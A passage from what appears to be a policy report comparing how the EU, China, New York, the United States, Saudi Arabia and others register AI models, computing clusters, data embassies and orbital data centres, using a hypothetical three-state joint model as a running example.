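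Membership gives a country computing time even if it is outside the EU, as Switzerland, Norway and Iceland are. Finnish law applies to the building, its staff and its electricity supply. Estonia's share of the time doesn't by itself entitle it to know what Polish researchers are computing. As the operator, CSC is best placed to see who runs which job.

An AI register would need one entry for LUMI itself and others for the models that people train on it. EuroHPC could file the entry for the machine, since it has its own legal personality and, unlike an airline consortium, is undoubtedly the owner. But it would make little sense to name EuroHPC or Finland as the developer of every model trained in Kajaani. A Danish start-up that trained a model there would know far more about it than either of them.

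In June 2024, the EU's governments added "AI factories", which provide supercomputing services for AI, to EuroHPC's tasks, as Aletihad's *European Council adopts regulation on use of supercomputing in AI development* (2024) reports. The change was meant to help start-ups and smaller companies train models. A further amendment took effect on 20 January 2026, according to the European Commission's *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe’s AI and quantum capabilities* (2026). It covers AI gigafactories, much bigger facilities for which the Commission has spoken of around 100,000 advanced chips each.

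Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026), a short summary by a digital policy group, highlights that the gigafactory rules include a "majority ownership" rule for the consortia, exclude "high-risk vendors" from the supply chain, and let the EU own a share of the computing time, which it passes on to European start-ups. An EU body owns the LUMI machine itself. If a gigafactory's consortium owns the machine and the EU owns only time on it, the EU will have to get any information it wants about other users through the contract or separate AI laws.

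### A data centre that the host may not enter

A host state can also promise not to inspect a data centre on its soil. Luxembourg made Estonia this promise in an agreement they signed on 20 June 2017. Estonia wanted copies of its essential records abroad so that its government could keep working if it lost its servers at home. Luxembourg offered space in a state-owned data centre.

Under Article 2 of the agreement (copy from ComplexDiscovery, 2022), Luxembourg leases the premises to Estonia for a fee, provides them in full working condition and gives Estonia's representative access. Article 3 makes the premises "inviolable" and exempts them from search, requisition and seizure for debts. No Luxembourg official, including police and judges, may enter the premises or access the data without Estonia's approval (Euronews, 2019).

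The land under Estonia's data centre is still Luxembourg's, and Estonia pays rent. Luxembourg has given up the power to enforce its law inside the room, but not the territory itself. Estonia's chief information officer, Siim Sikkut, therefore overstated the agreement when he told Euronews that "it's our territory, our jurisdiction". ERR News' *Data embassy bill passes first reading in Riigikogu* notes that the data centre is not a diplomatic mission, although it has similar immunities. *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies* (Meenagh, Koroleva and Imam, 2025) adds that the two countries needed a special agreement because the convention on diplomatic relations wasn't thought sufficient to cover a stand-alone data centre.

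The host state therefore provided the physical services, while Estonia controlled the data and access to the premises. If A gave C the same rights over the joint cluster, A's inspectors could no longer enter freely to count the chips. A could still cut off the power, but that would break its promise to keep the premises working. C would then be the obvious state to keep the main register entry, since nobody else could verify it without C's permission.

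Luxembourg took a fairly small risk, because it knew its tenant and because the servers held another government's records. A host that gave the same protection to a company training powerful models would know less about what it was protecting.

Saudi Arabia has proposed something closer to that. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025, with a month for comments. Meenagh and colleagues describe three kinds of hub:

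- A private hub, which a foreign government runs for its own use and under its own law.
- An extended hub, which a private operator runs under a foreign government's law, with agreements with both that government and the Saudi authority.
- A virtual hub, in which a service provider in Saudi Arabia offers its customers the law of a designated foreign state. That state's courts have jurisdiction over the customers' content, and Saudi courts can assist them.

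Under the draft, a foreign government with a hub would have to ensure compliance with international law and with restrictions on how the technology is used, and cooperate with the Saudi authorities. These duties resemble those of a flag state, and they would depend just as much on the foreign government's willingness to supervise a business outside its borders.

The draft had not become law by 21 January 2026, when Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026) appeared. In June, *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), an unofficial source from the blog Across Africa News, still described it as under review. On 6 October the Saudi data authority began consulting on a different change. Akin's *Saudi Data And AI Authority Proposes Amendments To Implementing Regulations* (2026) summarises the proposal, which would generally require organisations covered by the country's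 data protection law to store personal data inside the kingdom, while still allowing transfers abroad under that law.

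## National and EU registers of AI, 2022 to 2026: who must file

Governments that register AI have mostly paid little attention to where the computers are. China and the EU require filings from companies that offer AI on their markets, and New York will require them from large developers starting 1 January 2027. The United States also required reports on large clusters and their locations, but that requirement ended with the executive order that created it. Where a joint project must register therefore depends mainly on which member counts as the developer or provider, and each law defines those terms differently.

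### Filing to enter a market: China and the EU

China's register is the oldest of these. McKernon and colleagues trace it to rules on recommendation algorithms the government announced in 2021 and expanded in 2022 and 2023. A developer must file if its algorithm generates new content or has what the rules call "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". Within ten days of publication, the developer must report the provider's name and the algorithm's field of application, and submit a self-assessment.

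In China, the duty to file depends on how a service might influence the public, not on the model's size or where the chips are. The country's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China. A company that trained a model there but sold it only abroad would not have to file under them. Anyone can look up the basic entries, but companies' self-assessments go only to the government.

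The EU also bases registration on a system's use. Its database of high-risk systems covers purposes such as education, law enforcement, migration and critical infrastructure. McKernon and colleagues describe it as mainly a contact directory, because other parts of the AI Act contain the safety requirements. Most entries will be public, but those for policing, migration and border control will go into a restricted section. In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, so the database can't yet show much of what is on the market.

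If ten companies built exam-marking tools on a joint model, each would have to register its own tool, so this database would have ten entries for tools built on one model. The model itself wouldn't get an entry just for being powerful.

A separate EU duty covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training passes 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or after the provider learns that it will. A developer that plans its training run carefully may therefore have to notify the Commission before the run ends. The AI Act presumes that a model above this threshold poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could do large-scale harm across the EU. The provider can argue that its model doesn't. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the provider must notify the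 Commission again if that argument relied on incomplete or incorrect information, or if the facts have materially changed. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classifies as posing systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

A provider outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative inside it before putting a general-purpose model on the EU market, unless the model is open-source and poses no systemic risk. The representative keeps a copy of the technical documentation and answers questions from the Commission's AI Office. It must resign if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules. Its role is stronger than that of the local company that represented the *Saiga*'s owner in Saint Vincent, because it has duties of its own. But it has only the documents the provider hands over, and it can't let the Commission's officials into a data centre in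 state A.

### The provider of a consortium's model

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* address consortia directly. The Commission published them on 18 July 2025, about two weeks before the duties for these models took effect. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary, if a consortium develops a model, or other companies develop one for it, the provider is typically the coordinator or the consortium itself, depending on the facts and the contracts. The law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, reads the coordinator as the usual provider and the consortium as the alternative.

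If a contractor develops a model for a client and the client puts it on the EU market, the client is the provider. The client remains the provider if it then uploads the model to another company's online repository. In both cases, the Commission treats the organisation that brings the model to market as the provider, even if it did none of the engineering.

In the joint project, the company from C that ran the training would not automatically be the provider. If A, B and C set up a coordinating office that offered the model in the EU, that office would probably have to notify the Commission. It would need a contract entitling it to C's training records, since otherwise it would be responsible for documents it had never seen.

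The guidelines give the Commission one organisation to deal with, which is simpler than the ICAO plan that made every member of a joint airline liable. But the members write the contracts, so they have some freedom to choose that organisation, and they might pick a small office with few assets. The Commission can go by the facts rather than the contract, which should discourage the most obvious attempts to do this. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* notes that the guidelines are not legally binding, although the Commission will use them in enforcement. A court could therefore assign the role to a different member.

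A consortium with no legal personality, such as SAS, might also be able to act as a provider, because the AI Act's definition includes public authorities and "other" bodies as well as companies. It is less clear who would pay if the Commission fined it.

The list of providers can also grow after a model's release. According to Freshfields, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes such a change when the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model.

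Suppose the company from C trained the joint model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the company from B later used another 1.2 × 10²⁵ to improve its own copy. That is 40% of the original, which is above the one-third threshold, so B's company would become the provider of the new version and would have to file separately if it sold that version in the EU. This rule would suit a consortium whose members develop their own copies of the weights separately. It would be less useful if they made many small changes, each below the threshold.

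### New York's register of developers

New York's law requires whoever trained the model to register. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and its final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, and OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that must use it, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the law a week later.

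New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore require a notification to the EU but no registration in New York. *Definitions* also defines a frontier developer as a person who trained or started training a frontier model. The developer counts as large, and has to register, if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

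New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model wholly or partly in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement gives the developer's names, its main place of business, its offices in the state and three people to contact. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or has done so in the previous five years. For a publicly traded developer, the threshold is 50%.

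The ownership list would show officials which foreign companies or state funds own a joint venture. But the statement doesn't have to include a description of a model, the amount of compute used to develop it or the location of a cluster. Developers provide some information about their models under other duties, such as publishing safety frameworks and reporting serious incidents. The office running the register must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details.

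New York's RAISE Act can cover a company wherever it is headquartered, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A model that a foreign company trains abroad comes under the law if the company offers it in New York. The law exempts academic research by accredited colleges and universities, but only those in New York.

The definitions cover joint development, since a "person" can be a partnership, a joint venture, a syndicate or a "group of persons acting in concert". But the list is of private bodies and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". If A, B and C created an organisation by treaty to train their model, as European governments created CERN, that organisation would apparently not have to register. A private company that ran the training for them might still have to.

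The revenue test could also exclude a joint venture. An affiliate is a person who controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it. If three companies each owned a third of a new venture and none controlled it, their revenue might not count towards the $500 million. The venture would have had no revenue in the year before it started, so it could train a frontier model without being "large". New York could argue that the three companies were acting in concert and were together the developer. Their combined revenue would then probably count, but it is unclear from the definitions which reading applies.

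The law also covers sales incompletely. A developer must renew its statement when ownership of the model changes, but a buyer that took no part in the training doesn't fit the definition of a frontier developer. The buyer is in much the same position as the Peruvian firm that bought a satellite in orbit. But the penalty clause applies to "any person" who deploys or operates the model without a current filing, so New York could try to use it against the buyer.

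That penalty, $1,000 for each day without a filing, is small for a company of this size. A full year comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of $500 million. Chip Dispatch links the register with fines of $1 million, and $3 million for repeat violations, but National Law Review treats those fines as a separate provision for failures such as not reporting an incident or making certain misleading statements. A state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement against unregistered companies would work, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The large developers will probably file anyway, since filing costs little and operating without a filing is illegal.

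California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026, and one in Illinois takes effect a year later. Both require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Illinois also requires independent audits. In The Paypers' comparison, only New York requires developers to register.

### The American duty to report clusters

In 2023 the United States came close to having a register of computing clusters. In Executive Order 14110, President Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster, including its location and total computing power.

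Until Commerce set its own definition, the duty covered machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s". They also had to be capable, in theory, of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. "Transitively" means that if one machine connects to a second and the second to a third, all three are part of the cluster, even if the first and third have no direct link.

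A cluster at this threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations, which was the order's reporting threshold for most models. Real training runs take longer because they fall short of the maximum. The order set a much lower reporting threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. If each chip could perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, the cluster would need 100,000 chips, the number the European Commission has mentioned for a gigafactory.

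The order separately directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer that used their services to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of those services would have had to pass on the same information. If B were the United States and its company rented out the joint cluster as a cloud service, these rules might have covered the consortium's training run even though the machines were in A.

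In January 2024, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as likely developers. That September it published a proposal for regular reporting in the Federal Register (2024). The proposal redefined a cluster as machines "transitively connected by data center networking of greater than 300 Gbit/s" and dropped the requirement that they be in one data centre. It kept almost the same threshold for computing power.

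This omission matters for a cluster that crosses a border. Under the order, machines in countries A and C would have counted as two clusters, each possibly too small to report. Under Commerce's definition, a fast enough connection could have made them one cluster, although a company might have argued that a cable between two countries was not "data center networking".

Commerce's proposal was more specific than the order about who had to report. It applied to American citizens and permanent residents, organisations set up under American law (including their foreign branches) and individuals in the United States. An American company would have had to report a cluster it acquired abroad. A company incorporated in another country could apparently have owned one in Texas without reporting it, unless it used an American subsidiary, as foreign investors often do. So although reports under the order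 were to include each cluster's location, whether a company had to report would have depended mostly on its nationality.

Companies would have notified Commerce every quarter of any large training run or new cluster, including those planned for the next six months. Commerce would then have given them 30 days to answer questions about security, safety tests, and who owned and who held the model weights. Asking about both would have been useful for a joint project, where three governments might own a model while one company held the files. The answers would have been confidential. Commerce thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

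President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as "now defunct" in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. Commerce had based its proposal on the order and appears never to have issued a final rule. No general federal register seems to have replaced it by late 2026. Mondaq notes that the Trump administration favours one federal AI law over separate state laws. Such a law could override New York's register, depending on its terms.

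### A national register modelled on other industries

McKernon and colleagues published their proposal for national registers of AI models in the same month as Commerce's rule. Their main argument is that governments know much less about frontier AI than about products they consider risky in other industries. They give these American and European examples:

- **Food, drugs and medical devices.** Food facilities that supply the United States must register their address and the kinds of food they handle. Drug makers list their products and manufacturing activities. Medical devices carry unique identifiers so that regulators can track each version.
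- **Chemicals.** Under the EU's REACH regulation, companies must register any substance they make in or import into the EU in quantities above one tonne a year. They supply safety data, which authorities evaluate, and need special authorisation for the most worrying substances.
- **Nuclear material.** An American register of products containing nuclear material records their design, radiation safety and limits on use. The regulator also inspects manufacturers.
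- **Dangerous pathogens and toxins.** American laboratories must disclose which agents they handle, who has access and how they keep them secure. Inspectors confirm this information, and key staff undergo background checks.

Compared with these, the AI register would be modest. Developers would file before releasing a model to the public and review the entry twice a year. They would describe the model, the hardware they used, the model's security and how they would monitor it after release. The government would run the register itself and keep sensitive information confidential. It would not use the register to license developers or impose safety standards.

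McKernon and colleagues recommend this lighter approach because tests and standards for AI safety are still immature, and because licensing would slow releases and provoke opposition from companies. The first reason is stronger, since inspectors need a standard to inspect against. But it weakens the comparison with other industries. The registers for chemicals and pathogens are useful partly because officials check what companies report, and an AI register without inspections would rely much more on developers' honesty.

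They also want the registration threshold set just above the most capable models of 2024, so that governments would learn about the next generation without making companies register old products. They would measure capability by model size, compute and training data until better tests exist. They add that smaller, specialised models for high-risk fields may also need registering.

In two of these industries, several organizations can hold the same hazard. Each laboratory that holds a dangerous pathogen registers separately, even if it got its sample from another laboratory. On that model, B's company and C's company would each register their own copy of the weights. Under REACH, companies that register the same substance share one set of safety data, which a lead company submits, but each also files its own identity and tonnage. Similarly, C's company could submit the test results for an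 AI consortium, while every partner files its own name and role.

### The joint model on each register

Suppose the company from C trained the joint model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations on a cluster above the American threshold. It has revenue of more than $500 million a year and offers the model to the public only in D. The table shows whether each set of rules would produce an entry if it were the law in each of the four states.

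| Rules | In A (cluster) | In B (owner) | In C (operator) | In D (users) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's filings | No | No | No | Yes, possibly one for the algorithm and one for the model |
| EU high-risk database | No | No | No | Only for high-risk uses, with an entry for each system |
| EU notification of general-purpose models | No | No | No | Yes, with another for each heavily modified version |
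| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | No | Only if staff develop or operate the model there | Yes |
| Commerce's 2024 proposal (never in force) | Probably not | Yes, for the cluster | Yes, for the training run and possibly the cluster | No |
| McKernon and colleagues' 2024 proposal | Probably not | Probably not | Probably | Probably |

None of the enacted rules would require the cluster's owner to file anything just for owning it. B's company could buy 100,000 chips, install them in A and rent them to C without appearing on any of these registers. Only the American reporting duty would have covered the purchase, and only if B were the United States.

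The model could easily appear on two lists if the cluster were in New York and the users in the EU. C's company would register in New York because it trained the model there. The provider, which might be a coordinating office with a different name, would notify the Commission. New York would publish the developer's name and the Commission would publish the model's name, with no shared identifier to link the two entries.

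The opposite problem would arise if A, B and C built the model for their own officials and never sold it. China's rules on generative AI and the EU's rules on general-purpose models would not apply, because nobody would be offering it to the public or putting it on the market. New York's rules would apply only if a large private developer did some of the work in the state. Because it is mostly companies that must file, a model that governments train and use themselves could be as powerful as any commercial one and still not appear on any AI register.

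## Computing centres run from abroad or in orbit, 2024 to 2026

The AI registers in China, the EU and New York mostly don't take into account where the machines are. This is more likely to cause trouble when foreign companies run the data centres. American companies run many of the largest ones outside the United States, and several companies now plan to put data centres in orbit, where there is no host state.

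### Counting foreign operators

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often a data centre's operator comes from another country. They searched 193 countries, excluding the United States, and found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 of them. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each country, then manually checked the news articles, government announcements and industry reports it led to. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024.

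Richardson and colleagues counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it. They used reported investment, about $360 billion in total, as a proxy for compute because few projects publish their chip counts.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
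| Chinese company (inside or outside China) | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Other domestic company | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | Negligible | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these made up nearly half of the investment. More than a third of the investment went to projects with no identified operator. If American companies turned out to run all of those too, their share of the investment would rise to 84%. Some operators are unidentified because planned data centres often haven't announced who will run them.

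There are other reasons for caution. Some governments, China's in particular, reveal little about their computing projects. The same money buys different amounts of compute in different countries, because construction wages vary and large buyers get discounts. The search question also included the phrase "sovereign compute projects", so it may have turned up government-backed projects more readily than ordinary commercial ones.

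Richardson and colleagues call an operator a "jurisdictional hook" because its home government can use its authority over the company to reach a data centre abroad. They estimate that the United States has a legal claim over about 76% of the world's compute. They start with an industry estimate that 54% is on American soil and add 48% of the remainder. This sum is rough because it combines computing capacity with investment, some of it in projects not yet built. A legal claim also falls short of control, and they expect that the United States would have to negotiate with the host states before using it.

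These figures suggest that a register should seek information from both the host state and the operator's home state. A host state can find a data centre through its building permits and electricity supply, even if no newspaper has named the operator. The operator's home state can more easily get the customer records. A United States law requiring the country's companies to register their foreign sites could alone cover about half of the investment in the dataset. But for most of the projects, an outsider using public sources couldn't tell which government to ask. A host state could fix this fairly easily by requiring each data centre to name its operator in the register.

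*The Rise of Sovereign AI* is a newer count by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It covers 185 government-backed AI projects up to June 2026, including models, datasets and data centres. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner. Four-fifths of those, or about half of all infrastructure and model projects, involve an American company. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% after the count was first published in April.

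This count is weaker evidence about control than the earlier study's, because a "partner" may only have sold the chips. Nvidia supplies chips to 45% of the infrastructure projects, but that doesn't give it access to customers' logs. The two counts also cover different kinds of projects, so they don't show whether foreign operation has become more or less common since 2024.

### Who runs the campus in Abu Dhabi

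The UAE-US AI Campus is an example of a single site that involves many companies. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) describes a plan for up to 5 gigawatts of data centres on about 26 square kilometres near Abu Dhabi. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati technology group G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. When the partners announced the cluster in May 2025, they said G42 would build it and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it.

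Another Emirati company, Khazna Data Centers, is constructing the buildings. One of its executives said in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) that workers had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings within about a year of the announcement, and that Khazna expected to hand over capacity to customers in 2026. Khazna would presumably continue to run the power and cooling while OpenAI and Oracle ran the computers. On a form with one space for "operator", either Khazna or OpenAI and Oracle could be a correct answer.

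It is less clear who will own the chips. The users may be almost anywhere. The UAE's ambassador to Washington said the campus could "serve roughly half the world's population", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). The UAE corresponds to state A in the joint model example, the United States to state C, and dozens of countries to state D. As in that example, neither the host nor the operators' home state could get complete information from its own companies.

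The campus may also be split into several sites. Iran hit two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and in April its military identified Stargate as a target in a video. According to The National, Reuters reported in September that the UAE was reworking the 5-gigawatt plan into a network of smaller sites, some underground. The first phase was going ahead, but it was unclear in late October how far it had got.

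If engineers connected these sites to train one model, registering each building separately would hide the size of the cluster. Publishing the sites' exact locations would help anyone planning another strike, so the public part of such a register would probably have to omit them.

### Export licences as a register

The campus depends on American chips, which gives the United States another source of information. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, changed its rules for the UAE on 10 July 2026. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* explains that the licence exceptions require BIS to approve each recipient by name, contrary to some press reports that described military goods and AI chips as now licence-free for the country.

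Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out how the approvals work. Advanced AI chips going to the UAE still need a licence unless the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The list has three groups:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- Two Emirati companies, which Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* names as G42 and Core42.
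- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

Other companies can apply, and BIS judges each application on American security and foreign policy interests and the applicant's record of complying with export rules. G42 and Core42 have automatic approval for only 270 days. By 6 April 2027 they must either become "U.S. companies", a term the rule's preamble doesn't define, or apply as other companies do. If they became U.S. companies, the campus's main builder would be American, like its operators, and the UAE's role would be closer to a landlord's.

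This list resembles a register in that BIS keeps it, each entry names a company accountable for how it uses the chips, and losing approval has consequences. But an entry doesn't show how many chips a company has, which building they are in or what models it trains on them.

Approval may reduce what BIS learns, because an approved company no longer has to apply for a licence for each purchase. BIS expects about 50 fewer applications a year across all the goods the rule covers. It still has an export control officer in the UAE and works with the local authorities to monitor trade in sensitive goods. This helps it find out whether chips have gone missing, but not what the remaining chips are computing.

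A second rule took effect on 19 November, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, in any country, that provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported on 16 November that the rule would bring much more scrutiny to chip sales for third-party data centres.

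The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the limit, less than 1% of the chips in a 100,000-chip cluster.

The rule applies only if the seller has "knowledge" of where the chips are going and whom they will serve. To stop sellers from avoiding this knowledge, BIS requires them to get information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls a customer. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, BIS presumes that the seller knew. A seller may need a licence when the direct customer is from an unlisted country but is training a model for a Chinese company.

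The operator therefore gives the seller a file on the data centre's customers, and BIS can demand that file from the seller without sending American inspectors into the building. The host state didn't ask for the file and may never see it. The limit also applies across "linked data centers", separate sites connected so that they work as a single pool, so the UAE couldn't avoid it by splitting the campus into separate sites.

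The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but its coverage has an odd gap because it exempts certain parties with American ties. An American-run data centre in Malaysia may therefore need no licence, even if a Malaysian-run one nearby does. The United States has other ways to require its own companies to report, but its requirement to report large clusters ended in 2025.

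The joint model's chips would involve a fifth government, because the state that exports them may not be the host, the home of the owner or operator, or the market. The exporting state can ask who the customers are before it allows the next shipment. This leverage is strongest while the consortium is still buying chips. Once they are installed, the exporting state can fine the seller or stop future sales, but it needs the host's cooperation to switch anything off.

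An exporting state also collects this information for its own purposes. BIS wants to know whether Chinese companies are getting access to the chips, not whether a model is safe to release, and it has no general reason to share its files with the other members of a consortium. Richardson and colleagues also point out that export controls only work while the rest of the world depends on American chips. Every AI project in their dataset that disclosed its chips used American designs, but buyers could eventually find substitutes.

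### Data centres in orbit

A data centre in orbit is a group of satellites that carry AI chips and run on solar power. *In space, everyone can hear you stream* (LaRivee and Petit, 2026) reports that the American company Starcloud trained the first large language model in space in late 2025, and that Axiom Space launched its first computing nodes in January 2026. Both projects are small compared with what companies have planned.

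*To ODC or not to ODC* (Shi and Christensen, 2026) lists nine orbital computing projects as of May. SpaceX planned a million satellites, Starcloud 88,000 and Blue Origin 51,600. The largest Chinese project, by ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab, planned 2,800, while an Indian company planned six and a Japanese one at least three. Just over 15,000 satellites of all kinds were active at the time.

On 25 November 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American communications regulator, approved SpaceX's plan to launch one million satellites as orbital data centres. SpaceX expects to start launching as early as 2028 (CBS News, *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*). Under the FCC's deadlines, it must have its first satellite working by November 2033 or lose the permission (New Atlas, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*),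 and it must complete the constellation by November 2040 (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*).

SpaceX may well build far fewer than that. Chips produce a lot of heat, and a vacuum has no air or water to carry it away. Tokos (2026), in *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk*, adds that repairs would be difficult and that radiation from the sun would wear out the cooling panels. SpaceX itself described the technology as unproven in the filing for its stock market listing. LaRivee and Petit put the cost at seven to ten times that of a data centre on the ground, though they think SpaceX could cut this premium by more than half. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) also reports objections from the Secure World Foundation and the American Astronomical Society about collisions, re-entries and interference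 with telescopes.

The United States would almost certainly register these satellites, because an American company would own, launch and operate them. The Registration Convention requires an entry for each satellite, and a million entries would be more than 60 times the number of satellites that states had registered by October 2023.

Each SpaceX satellite is supposed to generate up to 250 kilowatts, so it would take at least 800 of them to match the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi. A model trained across them would have used 800 separately registered objects. The Convention requires only an object's "general function", so each entry could give the function as "computing", with nothing to show that the satellites had worked together.

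Licences wouldn't provide much information about the models either. The FCC's terms for SpaceX cover orbits, backup radio frequencies, debris and deadlines. Shi and Christensen explain that no American agency has clear authority over new kinds of activity in space, and that the Commerce Department has proposed only a voluntary certificate. Many of the planned satellites would communicate mainly by laser, which the ITU's system for coordinating radio frequencies doesn't fully cover.

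### Why the satellite's registry doesn't settle the law

*In orbit* (Lupi and de Sá e Frade, 2026) treats the registering state's jurisdiction under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty as only the first layer of law. If a US-registered satellite processed personal data about people in the EU, its operator might also have to comply with EU rules on sending data abroad. The EU's AI Act could also apply if the system did something the Act classifies as high-risk.

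These laws apply to computers in orbit because they don't depend on where a computer is. Giannoni-Crystal (2026), in *Will In-Space Data Centers Take Privacy Laws Beyond Earth?*, gives the example of a New York law that requires a company to report a data breach if it affects residents of the state. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) similarly covers a company with no office in the EU if it offers services to people there or monitors their behaviour. Giannoni-Crystal argues that the GDPR would also apply to a satellite registered by an EU member state, much as it applies to ships on a member state's register.

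A consortium could avoid one reason for the GDPR to apply by choosing a state of registry outside the EU, but the other reasons would still apply if it had European users. The duty under EU law to notify the Commission of powerful general-purpose models would be the same for a model trained in orbit.

Enforcing these laws is harder. When Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to suspend its service in 2025, the app disappeared from app stores but the website stayed online. DeepSeek had no presence in the EU and didn't cooperate. Giannoni-Crystal expects regulators to have more success with orbital data centres for now, because the operators will still have ground stations, property or customers in some country. This may change if satellites increasingly pass data to one another and need fewer ground stations.

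Vishal Sharma's JURIST commentary, *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026), is much more pessimistic. He calls these satellites "Legal Ghost Ships", beyond the reach of any audit or subpoena, and argues that states can't easily inspect them or shut them down. He is right that nobody can send an inspector to look at the chips, but SpaceX has offices and engineers in the United States, where a court can order the company to hand over records or switch a satellite off. Every other government is in a much worse position, because none can cut a satellite's power over the objections of the operator's home state, as a host state can with a data centre on the ground.

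The EU may respond by making registration a condition of access to its market. Lupi and de Sá e Frade describe a draft EU Space Act under which certain companies could supply "space-based data" in the EU only if it came from satellites in an EU registry. The draft defines the term broadly, as data received from outer space. It is unclear whether this would include a chatbot's answers if the model ran in orbit. If it did, American satellites would have to be in the registry before these companies could supply their answers to EU customers, much as the EU's AI rules apply to foreign developers. The text was still under negotiation in July 2026.

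### The digital flag state

Joseph Yaffe would prefer the satellite's registry to be decisive. In Bloomberg Law's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* (2026), he imagines an American bank that sends its fraud detection model to a satellite. Twenty minutes later the satellite passes over a country under American sanctions, and the bank's lawyers can't be sure whether the bank has exported the model. Yaffe is a senior executive at Aetherflux, which plans its own orbital data centres, so he has a commercial interest in the answer.

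He borrows the idea of a flag state from shipping and proposes three principles. First, regulators would treat an American satellite as American soil for data privacy and export control throughout its orbit. Second, other countries' data laws would apply only at the ground stations that send and receive the data, and only the law of the satellite's flag state would apply in between. Third, passing over a country would have no legal effect. To qualify, an operator would have to prove with cryptographic checks that its hardware was isolated and that nobody had tampered with it.

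The third principle seems easy to accept. No state has sovereignty in orbit, and a satellite that crosses a country in a few minutes without serving anyone there has an even weaker connection to it than an email passing through a local server. The first principle is a larger step than Yaffe suggests, because Article VIII covers the object and its personnel but doesn't mention data. LaRivee and Petit point out that "space data is not launched" and conclude that no legal framework governs it. That conclusion is too broad, since privacy laws based on where people live already cover some of it.

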